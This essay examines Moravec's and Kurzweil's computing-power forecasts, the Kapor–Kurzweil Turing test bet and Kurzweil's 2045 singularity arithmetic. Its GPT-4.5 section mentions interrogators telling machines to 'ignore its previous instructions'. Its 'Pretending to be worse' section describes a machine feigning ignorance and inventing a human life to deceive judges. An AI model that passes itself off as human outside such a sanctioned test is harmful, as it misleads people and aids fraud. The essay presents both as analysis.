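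In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain would take 10^16 calculations per second, while a personal computer provided a little more than 10^9. That gap is about 23 doublings, so if power doubled every year, a $1,000 computer would match the brain in about 2028. Kurzweil read 2025 off his chart, and a formula in the book's appendix gives 2023. Both dates are earlier because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. It had been three years early in the twentieth century and two years in the middle, and he put it at one year by 2005.

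His appendix derives this acceleration from a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available to its discoverers:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

These two equations give exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. The growth rate of W then increases exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

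The model assumes that a given amount of money and computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, engineers may need growing resources just to keep the doubling time from lengthening. The derivation can't settle which is true. Kurzweil's evidence is historical, a curve that he fitted to the computers of the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

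The formula gives 5 × 10^10 for 2005, some way above the "more than 10^9" that he attributes to that year's personal computers. For 2026 it gives about 10^17.

Kurzweil's main date for the $1,000 brain is "around 2020", which is earlier than either the chart or the formula gives. He relies on two shortcuts. Chips designed for repetitive calculations, like those that draw video game graphics, might improve price-performance a thousandfold, which he says would cut about eight years off the 2025 date. Owners could also borrow the idle capacity of other computers on the internet, at least 99% of their total capacity, for another factor of 100 to 1,000. Together these would bring the date close to 2010, so "around 2020" assumes only part of the benefit. The second shortcut works only while few people use it, because if everyone ran an artificial brain at home, there would be little idle capacity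 left to borrow.

He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 early in the 2010s.

### Supercomputers kept to the schedule

The usual measure of a supercomputer is HPL, a benchmark in which the machine solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. These machines were the first to pass each level on it:

| Operations per second | Machine | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 |
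| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, United States | 2005 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner, United States | 2008 |
| 10^16 | K computer, Japan | 2011 |
| 10^17 | Summit, United States | 2018 |
| 10^18 | Frontier, United States | 2022 |

Both men's supercomputer forecasts were good. Moravec wrote that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough in a decade, and exactly a decade later Roadrunner had ten times his figure for the brain. The K computer reached Kurzweil's figure in 2011, as he had predicted in 2005. His 2001 essay gave 2010 as the date for reaching 2 × 10^16, which was about three years too early.

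Supercomputers can reach the brain's estimated computing power sooner than personal computers because governments can spend more on them. The K computer cost roughly a billion dollars, far more than the tens of millions that Moravec mentioned in 1998. A forecast for a $1,000 computer that matches the brain depends on computing getting cheaper, while a forecast for the largest supercomputer also depends on how much a state will pay.

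The fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 TOP500 list is LineShine in Shenzhen, which has nearly 14 million processor cores. According to TOP500 (2026), it reached 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second on the HPL benchmark, about 80% of its theoretical peak. That is equal to about 220 brains on Kurzweil's 2005 figure or 22,000 on Moravec's. On HPCG, a benchmark in which the processors spend much more of their time waiting for data, LineShine also ranked first in the world, but it reached 2.2 × 10^16 operations a second, equal to about two brains on Kurzweil's figure. The number of operations per second can therefore vary a hundredfold with the kind of work, even on the same machine with the same number format.

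### What $1,000 buys

Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Its peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number:

| Number format | Operations per second | Share of Moravec's 10^14 | Share of Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9 × 10^11 | 1/110 | 1/11,000 |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | A little over half | 1/180 |
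| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 2.3 times | 1/44 |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 9 times | 1/11 |

32-bit arithmetic seems the fairest choice for testing Moravec's forecast. His typical instruction adds two ten-digit numbers, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains that the 32-bit format keeps about seven digits. On this measure, computing power per dollar needs less than one more doubling to reach the 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000 that he forecast for about 2030.

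Allowing for inflation, the hardware Moravec forecast in 1998 is already available at about the price he had in mind. His $1,000 was worth about $1,950 in early 2025, when Nvidia released the RTX 5090 at $1,999. The card can perform 1.05 × 10^14 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. Shops often charged much more than the list price, and the buyer still needed a computer to put the card in. Even so, the forecast was close for one made 27 years ahead.

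Counting graphics cards is open to a serious objection, because Moravec's MIPS are for general-purpose computers, and a card reaches its peak speed only when it can do the same thing to thousands of numbers at once. A good desktop processor has 16 cores, each completing a few instructions per cycle at about five billion cycles a second. That comes to a few hundred billion instructions a second, several hundred times short of his target. But Moravec based his estimate on finding edges and motion at a million points in an image, which is the kind of repetitive work that graphics cards do well. It seems reasonable to count them for vision, and perhaps for other tasks that run well on them.

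Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic in every number format. Low-precision arithmetic is a fair test, because his projections are for the simple calculations of neural networks, which often work well with 16 bits or fewer. But even with 4-bit numbers, the $999 card of 2025 had a tenth of the computing power he had expected $1,000 to buy by around 2020. With 16-bit numbers, it fell short by a factor of 44. He was right about the kind of hardware, since the chips that made computing so much cheaper for AI did come from video games.

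Under his later estimate of the brain, 10^14 calculations per second, however, $1,000 already buys enough computing power in 16-bit arithmetic. His 2024 figure of 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar comes to 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000, which roughly agrees with the table.

Memory has lagged behind. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^13 bits of fast memory, his functional estimate of a person's memory, by around 2018. In 2018 that much cost roughly $10,000. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory, about a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure and less than a thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain holds.

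These prices also leave out running costs, as Our World in Data notes about its own series. The RTX 5080 draws up to 360 watts, 18 times as much as a brain. Running at full power all year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $470 of electricity, so spending on power would match the price of the card after a little over two years. That expense hardly matters if the machine replaces a $100,000 researcher, but it makes a $1,000 purchase price a less useful threshold than it was when computers used little power.

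### Why the doublings got slower

Epoch AI found that the number of operations per second that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general, and every 2.07 years for those that researchers used in machine learning. Over twenty years, these rates multiply price-performance by about 280 and 810, while annual doubling would multiply it by about a million.

More recent growth has been somewhat faster. Epoch AI also tracked the performance per dollar of AI chips from 2023 to 2025, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, which is still well short of annual doubling. The data cover only three years and mostly one company's products, so they can't show whether this rate will last.

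New number formats make some of the progress look faster. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman measured the speed of chips in 16-bit arithmetic, without regard to price. Formats designed for machine learning, and circuits specialised for its calculations, brought further gains. Those gains are real for anyone running a neural network, but engineers can't keep halving the number of bits, since five halvings reduce 32 bits to one.

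Kurzweil's own endnotes help to explain the slowdown. The number of transistors that a given sum buys had been doubling every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Smaller transistors also switched faster, so price-performance was doubling about every 13 months. Kurzweil also noted that in 2004 Intel had hit a "thermal wall": its faster processors were getting too hot, so it switched to putting more than one processor on a chip. He rightly saw this as a sensible way to control heat, but it also meant that speed, one of his two sources of growth, was running out. Desktop processors went from about 100 million cycles a second in 1994 to nearly 4 billion in 2004, but today's fastest run at only about 6 billion. The remaining source was the growing number of transistors, and doubling every two years or so is roughly what Moore's law alone would give.

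Moravec had considered that progress might stall. He recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers had listed detailed reasons why progress would soon end. Manufacturers then solved the problems, and progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, giving electronics perhaps another decade, he expected the same outcome, with components based on quantum interference taking over and the pace perhaps increasing further. Miniaturisation did continue, though with ordinary transistors, but the rapid rise in processor speed ended within that decade, roughly as the warnings had predicted.

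### What a wrong brain estimate costs

Kurzweil argued that his forecasts depend little on the accuracy of his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one.

| Brain estimate too low by | Doublings needed | Kurzweil's delay | At 12 months each | At 24 months each |
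|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 10 | 8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| A million | 20 | 15 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| A billion | 30 | 21 years | 30 years | 60 years |

In his endnotes, he starts from the same ten doublings in ten years, then shortens the ten years to eight because the doubling time is slowly shrinking. All three delays are right only if the first ten doublings take under ten months each, the next ten about eight months each and the last ten about seven.

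These figures are consistent with his formula. It gives delays of 8.6, 16.4 and 23.5 years for the $1,000 brain of 2023, and 6.4, 12.3 and 17.8 years for the much larger amounts of computing he expected in the late 2040s, when growth would be faster still. His figures fall between the two sets, but the growth the formula relies on didn't happen. If computing doubles every 2.46 years, the slowest rate Epoch AI measured, a thousandfold error adds about 25 years and a billionfold error more than 70.

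Smaller errors also matter more than people tend to assume. Alexander writes that the hundredfold difference between Moravec's 10^13 and a later estimate of 10^15 delays the date by only "a few years". A factor of a hundred is between six and seven doublings, which take nearly seven years at Moravec's rate from the late 1990s but 11 to 16 years at the rates Epoch AI measured. Buyers can shorten the delay by spending more, as governments did on supercomputers, but the resulting date is no longer for a $1,000 machine.

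Carlsmith considered 10^13 to 10^17 plausible for the brain, a range of about 13 doublings. With annual doubling, the earliest and latest dates for a $1,000 computer that matches the brain would be 13 years apart. At the measured rates, they are 23 to 33 years apart, so a forecaster needs a more precise estimate for the brain when computing improves more slowly.

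## Kurzweil's 2029 date and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, depends on software as well as the price of hardware. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by then. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell it from the people. Kurzweil gave the date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and in 2002 he bet on it against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus.

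### A decade for the software

Kurzweil expected affordable hardware to match the brain in about 2020, and he allowed roughly another decade for the software. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the terms of their wager and an argument from each side. In his argument, Kurzweil called the software the more difficult challenge.

He planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region processes information and then building a program that does the same. AI Impacts lists the premises that he gave for this in *The Singularity Is Near*:

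- Brain scanners double their overall resolution in space and time every year.
- Databases of brain scans, and the models that researchers build from them, also double in size about once a year.
- Researchers become able to model the brain soon after they get the tools and data to do it.

Even if scans and databases grow this fast, understanding may not. In 2002 Kurzweil wrote that scientists had reverse-engineered two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. If that number had doubled every year, it would have reached nearly 400 by 2006. To reach 400 in 2029, it would only have to double every six or seven years. Kurzweil must have expected understanding to grow far more slowly than data, but he gave no rate for it. The decade he allowed for software therefore looks like a judgement rather than a calculation from the trends.

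He also expected that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections up close. This would have left two to seven years to turn the recordings into a working mind by the end of 2029. He didn't think such scanners were strictly necessary, because the connections within a region follow patterns and researchers don't need to see every one.

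Brain mapping has progressed much more slowly than this plan required. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many. If the number of neurons mapped doubled every year, it would take until about 2043 to map a human brain in the same way, and a wiring diagram doesn't explain how the brain works.

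### The machines that learned by reading

Today's chatbots came from a different method. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and then learns from feedback on its answers. Neural networks borrow the idea of connected units from biology, but their designers did not copy these models from scans of brain regions.

Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that once an AI had basic language skills, it could improve them by rapidly reading all human literature and millions of websites. He thought of reading as the education of a machine whose design had already come from the brain. Language models, by contrast, acquired even their basic language skills by reading.

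His argument about the genome has held up better. He estimated that it holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. He concluded, as Erdil later did, that the brain's initial design is fairly simple and that learning supplies the rest. Similarly, the code that defines a language model's network is tiny compared with the billions of numbers the network learns. But if a simple design is enough, engineers may find one without looking inside a brain, which weakens the case for reverse-engineering it.

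A computer may still pass the test by 2029, in which case Kurzweil will have been right about the date and mostly wrong about the method. His defenders can say that his main claim was about the growth of computing and of information in general, and that this growth made it possible to train networks on so much text. That defence seems reasonable, but it means giving up the trends in brain scanning as evidence for the date, and those trends were his reason for allowing one decade for the software instead of three.

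### The rules

Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he helped found; if Kurzweil wins, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

Turing had not specified how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be, and the two men spent months negotiating such details. The result, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), provides for the following:

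- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who represent them, have a seat each and choose somebody with a middle-ground view for the third.
- The committee picks three judges, and three "human foils" who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
- Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, by text message. This makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
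- Any candidate may invent a life story.

The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils. Here is an invented example:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
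|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Judge B ranks the computer last, but its median rank is still higher than those of two foils. If Judges A and C call it human, it passes. The ranking keeps the computer from passing just because generous judges call all four candidates human. If two judges rank it last, it fails, even if they called it human.

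The ranking also makes the test partly a matter of luck. If the computer were a perfect imitator, the judges might as well rank the candidates at random, and it would meet the ranking condition in only 9 out of 16 trials, or about 56%. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. A perfect imitator would meet the condition at least once in three trials about 92% of the time, but in all three only about 18% of the time. The committee would have to settle this before any session, and its decision could determine who wins.

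Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win the bet. He may call for a session before the final one and choose the computer, provided that he finds the money, although the foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions. He would not lose the bet if the computer failed an early session.

The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether through an implant or the use of an external computer. In 2002 this was probably meant to exclude cyborgs. Under a strict reading, it now also bars judges from using a chatbot to help identify the machine, and foils from having a chatbot write their replies.

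### Kapor's argument from experience

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or win the quiz show Jeopardy, since both rely on remembering facts. He thought conversation was much harder because the judge can ask about anything in human life. People have bodies, senses and feelings, and learn mainly from experience. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words, so it isn't in books. A machine that had scanned a library would be like an idiot savant, and a smart judge could expose it by asking about experiences it had never had.

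Kapor also doubted that the brain's information processing accounts for everything people do when they are conscious. Hormones regulate emotion, for example, and emotion affects thought. He expected science to discard the idea of the brain as a computer, as it had discarded the older idea of the brain as a telephone switchboard.

Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that machines would also have bodies, in real or virtual reality. They would learn by dealing with people and by watching people interact in virtual worlds. He considered the hormone system far simpler than the brain's networks of neurons. He also pointed out that the Turing test measures performance rather than consciousness, so the machine has to respond to emotion as a person would, whether or not it feels anything.

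The point about performance is Kurzweil's best answer. To talk convincingly about the smell of rain, a machine needs to know only what people say about it, not how it smells. Kapor's argument works only if what people write reveals too little of their tacit knowledge for a machine to talk convincingly. Kurzweil agreed that most experience is not book learning and called this Kapor's most compelling argument, which is why his machines needed bodies. Both men therefore expected reading to be insufficient, and language models have since tested that expectation.

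### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, pretended to be a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the judges correctly identified the program almost 70% of the time, according to *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014).

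People around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet, but he refused to count the result. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, objected that the boy's age and poor English restricted the conversation, despite the organisers' claim that it was unrestricted. He also thought five-minute conversations made it easy to fool naive judges. In his own chat with Eugene, he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if it held two and he added two more. The program answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

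*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the event was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and that Kapor answered "Not at all". Kurzweil agreed, against his own financial interest, or at least his foundation's. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he had predicted a period of premature claims that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk. He added that by the time most people agreed that a machine had passed, machines would long since have been good enough.

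### GPT-4.5 against real people

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen made a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each of the study's 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

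Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, they told two of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In other games, they gave the models no character to play. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Character to play? | Students | Prolific participants | All |
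|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 had a character to play, interrogators judged it to be the human significantly more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. Without the character, it fooled them about half as often. Its knowledge and computing power were the same in both cases, so the test measured in large part how good the model's acting instructions were.

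The interrogators also made mistakes that a careful judge would probably avoid. They picked ELIZA over a real person in 23% of games, although ELIZA understands nothing. They made small talk in 61% of games. They did best when they typed something strange or told the machine to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either.

Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies for identifying a machine. Models trained mainly on text, without the bodies Kurzweil planned for them, answered such questions well, although Kapor had thought the questions would expose a machine and Kurzweil had agreed that reading would not be enough to answer them. Interrogators identified the models more easily by treating them as software.

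Still, the experiment falls well short of the bet's rules. A five-minute game had a median of eight messages, whereas a judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate, which is 24 times as long. If the chance of being caught were the same in every five minutes, it would have to be below 3% for the machine to have an even chance of lasting two hours. The interrogators also had no special skill, and Kurzweil could repeat most of what he said about Eugene Goostman, since the character was again a young person who might not know much and the conversations again lasted five minutes.

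The ranking condition might be easier for a model like GPT-4.5 to meet. It beat a human in nearly three quarters of its head-to-head games, so it would probably rank above two of the three foils in conversations this short. These data don't show whether it would still do so after two hours.

Skilled judges have set a higher standard in the past. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, used a panel of experts and reserved its grand prize for a program that passed robustly. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) notes that nobody ever won the grand prize and that the contest ended in 2020. Its record shows how hard expert judges are to fool, but it ended before today's chatbots existed, so it doesn't show whether current models could fool them. The same paper describes a public online game, run by Jannai and colleagues, in which people chatted briefly with either a person or a language model.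 They recognised the model only 60% of the time. This game is easier for a machine than the one Jones and Bergen used, because players had only one partner and so no real person to compare the model with.

The bet's rules require the committee to choose three judges "using its best judgment", but the judges don't have to be experts. Kapor wrote of a smart judge bent on exposing the machine, so his representative would presumably want people who study chatbots for a living. Kurzweil dismissed naive judges in 2014, so he would have little basis to object.

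### Pretending to be worse

A machine can fail a Turing test by knowing too much or replying too quickly. In the 2025 experiment, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a partner to be human because that partner didn't know something any AI would know. Jones and Bergen had to delay each of the machines' messages by an amount that depended on its length, since an instant reply would have been suspicious.

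Over two hours, a machine would have to hide much more. It would need to pretend not to know most of what it had read, make plausible mistakes in arithmetic, and act tired or bored. Turing had expected a machine to give wrong answers to sums on purpose. Unlike the human foils, who can describe their own lives, the machine would also have to invent a childhood, a family and a job, and keep the details consistent while three judges questioned it for six hours in total.

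In 2002 Kurzweil accepted that having to hide superhuman abilities made the test harder for a machine. He wrote that an AI would need to surpass human intelligence in order to pass for a human, and that he was betting this would happen. The hard part is knowing what an ordinary person would get wrong. This makes the test a lopsided measure of intelligence, because passing shows a wide range of human abilities, while a machine that fails may only be bad at hiding its intelligence. A machine could outdo every judge and human foil in most intellectual work and still lose the bet for Kurzweil.

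There is also the practical problem of finding someone to enter a machine. Companies generally train their assistants to admit that they are AI, and a convincing impostor is useful mainly to fraudsters. Somebody would have to prepare a model specially for the bet and pay for the session, for a $20,000 prize that goes to charity. Researchers have less reason to do this than they once did. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, reports that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that the focus on humanlike intelligence still influences how people discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

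### From passing as a person to matching everyone

Kurzweil kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In interviews about the book, he described the prediction more broadly, saying that AI would by then be able to do anything any person can do, at least as well.

Predicting that a machine will match any human at anything is different from the forecast Kurzweil bet on. To win the bet, a machine has to seem as human as two of three human foils, who might be a nurse, a teacher and a retired bus driver. To match any human at anything, it would have to equal the best surgeon at surgery and the best novelist at writing novels. The bet is also limited to text, so a machine could pass without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a towel. An AI that proves theorems beyond any mathematician has met part of the broader standard, but this ability doesn't help it pass as an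 ordinary person.

Kurzweil had connected the two forecasts in his 2002 argument. He claimed that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed Turing test, so passing would require fully human-level intelligence. He added that such a machine would soon surpass people, because it could combine human abilities with the speed, memory and easy sharing of knowledge that machines already had. The 2025 experiment shows that a model can win a short version of the test without matching people at everything. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, since he would not call five minutes a proper test, but nobody has established how long a conversation must be to rule out such a win.

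His recent statements have been consistent about the date. In September 2026, itmania.hu's Hungarian report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still held to about 2029. Two months later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* quoted him on merging with machines, including his remark that putting language and purpose inside a machine had "already been done". He doesn't mention the bet in that passage, and it would be a stretch to read the remark as a claim to have won.

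### The bet in late 2026

The bet appears to still be open. An April 2026 copy of its page shows no result, and there are no reports that either man has conceded, that the committee has held a session, or that the Long Now Foundation has ruled. Kurzweil has three more years, and perhaps little reason to pay for a session now when he can expect better models later.

Forecasters have favoured Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether an AI would pass the bet's test in time. By October 2025, 525 users had taken part, and their combined forecast gave an 85% chance that one would. On a related question, about a long Turing test with informed and adversarial judges, the forecast was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

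These forecasts are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. That should raise the chance of a pass, but it is still unsettled how many trials the computer needs to win.

Expert opinion has moved a long way towards Kurzweil's date. By his own account in 2014, AI experts at a Stanford conference held after his 1999 book thought that passing the test would take hundreds of years, if it ever happened. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, the consensus was 25 to 50 years. By 2014, he wrote, his date seemed to be the median view, and some people thought it too conservative. He is not a neutral source, but he did commit to 2029 when that forecast was unpopular.

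People sometimes retell that forecast as one about computing power. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article reprinted in Croatian, writes that in 1999 Kurzweil expected AGI once technology could perform a trillion operations a second, and dated this to 2029. But if that were the criterion, the forecast would already have been met when ASCI Red passed that speed in 1997, two years before Kurzweil's book came out.

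Kurzweil chose 2029 partly on the basis of hardware, but the bet depends on how well a machine converses. The rules don't mention the computer's speed, and the judges never learn it. A machine with a thousandth of the brain's estimated computing power would win him the bet if it talked well enough. His date for the Singularity, 2045, has no such test of behaviour, because he based it on how much computing power he expected the world to produce that year.

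## Kurzweil's 2045 singularity as a billionfold increase in computation

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares the computing power of all human brains with the computing power that the world would produce in a single year. The calculation takes three lines:

- All of humanity: 10^10 people × 10^16 cps each = 10^26 cps
- A year's production in the early 2030s: $10^12 of spending at 10^17 cps per $1,000 = 10^26 cps
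- A year's production in the mid-2040s: $10^12 of spending at 10^26 cps per $1,000 = 10^35 cps

Kurzweil projects that by the early 2030s, the machines built in a single year will match the computing power of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, a year's new machines would have a billion times that power, so he dates the Singularity to 2045.

Kurzweil's multiplier depends almost entirely on how much computing power $1,000 buys. His population and spending figures make little difference. He rounds the population up to ten billion, although he notes that it was about 6.1 billion in 2000. Using the smaller number would raise the multiplier from 1 billion to 1.6 billion, less than one doubling. He also assumes that annual spending on computation, a little over $100 billion in 2005, will reach $1 trillion by 2030 and stay there. This is cautious, because the same growth of about 10% a year would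 bring it to $4 trillion by 2045.

### A timetable that disagrees with itself

Going from 10^17 to 10^26 cps takes thirty doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, the doublings have to fit into the 13 years before 2045, about one every five months. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shrink from the one year he gave for 2005, but the growth formula in his appendix still gives about nine months for the late 2030s. The table compares the formula with what he writes in the chapter containing the calculation.

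| Date | What $1,000 buys, in Kurzweil's text | What $1,000 buys, by his formula |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | About a thousand brains, or 10^19 cps | 3 × 10^18 cps |
| Early 2030s | 10^17 cps, or ten brains | 1.5 × 10^19 cps (2032) |
| Mid-2040s | 10^26 cps, or all human brains | 2.4 × 10^24 cps (2045) |
| By 2050 | More than all human brains | 4 × 10^26 cps |

In the text, $1,000 buys the computing power of a thousand brains by 2030 but only ten a few years later. Kurzweil probably got the thousand by starting from one brain in 2020 and doubling every year. That starting point includes his two shortcuts, specialised chips and the idle capacity of other people's computers. The ten-brain figure, 10^17 calculations per second, leaves them out, and he adds in brackets that they would probably raise it to around 10^20.

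Starting from 10^20 would leave only twenty doublings, one every eight months instead of every five, which is close to the formula. But a year's production in the early 2030s would then come to 10^29 cps, a thousand times the figure for humanity. Kurzweil gives the whole range from 10^26 to 10^29 and calls it "roughly equal" to the capacity of all living people. If the low end is right, computing has to improve nearly twice as fast as his formula allows, while the high end would give machines a thousand times humanity's capacity more than a decade before the Singularity.

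He may have meant that the estimate for humanity has a similar range. Ten billion brains come to 10^29 cps if each needs 10^19, his figure for simulating the cells in detail. But the computing power produced in 2045 would then be only a million times greater, so this reading makes "roughly equal" accurate but contradicts his billionfold figure.

The dates in the last two rows of the table are strictly compatible, since the mid-2040s fall before 2050, but the formula multiplies computing power by about 170 between 2045 and 2050. If $1,000 bought enough computing power to match all human brains in 2045, it would buy more than a hundred times that by 2050, and Kurzweil would hardly have described that as merely exceeding all human brains. The formula supports the later date. It puts the computing power produced in 2045 at about 24 million times humanity's and reaches a billion times in 2049,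 or in 2047 if spending continues to grow by 10% a year.

An error of two to four years is small in a forecast made forty years ahead. The acceleration that the formula assumes is a much bigger problem. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that, after inflation, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, which is one doubling every 16 months. His formula gives about 220,000-fold for the same period, about twenty times as much. He nevertheless concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

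By Kurzweil's recent figure, $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second. Reaching 10^26 for the same price would take another 39 doublings. At one doubling every 16 months, that would take until about 2076. Reaching it by 2045 would require a doubling every six or seven months.

### Why a billion?

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil compares the computing power of all human brains alive at one time with that of only the machines made in one year. It thinks the difference is small in practice if computers last only a few years. If production doubles every year, the output of all earlier years adds up to no more than the latest year's, so the total is at most twice Kurzweil's figure. Recent data fit this quite well. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old.

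AI Impacts' other, more serious objection is that if the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when the new machines have a billion times humanity's computing power rather than an equal amount. Kurzweil says only that parity in the early 2030s would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence".

But in the same passage Kurzweil argues that machines would already be ahead of people at parity in computing power. They would remember accurately, share skills easily and always run at full capacity, whereas humanity uses its 10^26 cps poorly. If he is right, a world that adds more than one humanity's worth of such intelligence every year has surely been transformed already. AI Impacts doubts this argument as well, because machines can have some advantages over people without being better overall. In that case parity might change little, but the same doubt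 applies to a billionfold lead.

AI Impacts suggests that the number might make some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. That seems to be its best use, because a factor of a billion leaves room for large mistakes. Even if a brain needed 10^19 cps, the machines built in one year would still have a million times the computing power of all humanity. Kurzweil, however, presents 2045 as the date of the singularity rather than the latest plausible date.

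Kurzweil also gives a criterion that doesn't depend on computing power. In the questions and answers for the book, he says that the Singularity will come when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* observes that his Singularity is vaguer than that of earlier writers, who meant the arrival of machine superintelligence. Kurzweil gives no argument connecting the speed of progress with the billionfold increase in computation. Progress might be too fast to follow when machines have a thousandth of humanity's computing power, if those machines are very good at research, or it might still not be at 10^35 cps.

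### A smaller brain brings the date forward

The multiplier also depends on how much computing power a brain has.

| One brain | All of humanity | 10^35 cps compared with humanity | Production needed for a billionfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 cps | 10^24 cps | 100 billion times | 10^33 cps |
| 10^16 cps | 10^26 cps | 1 billion times | 10^35 cps |
| 10^19 cps | 10^29 cps | 1 million times | 10^38 cps |

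If a brain performs 10^14 cps instead of 10^16, the world needs only a hundredth as much computing power for a billionfold lead. The Singularity then arrives four to five years earlier by Kurzweil's formula, or almost nine years earlier at one doubling every 16 months.

Under a compute-equivalence definition, if a neuroscientist lowered the estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of a hundred, every computer would count as a hundred times more powerful relative to a human brain. Yet the computers of 2045 would still run the same programs at the same speed, and people would be exactly as clever as before. A definition based on what machines can do avoids this problem, because we can check whether a machine has proved a theorem without knowing how much a brain computes.

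Kurzweil has gone back to the lower estimate of 10^14 cps and kept the date of 2045. That estimate would make up for only part of the slower growth in computing, moving the date from 2076 to about 2067.

### From trillions to millions

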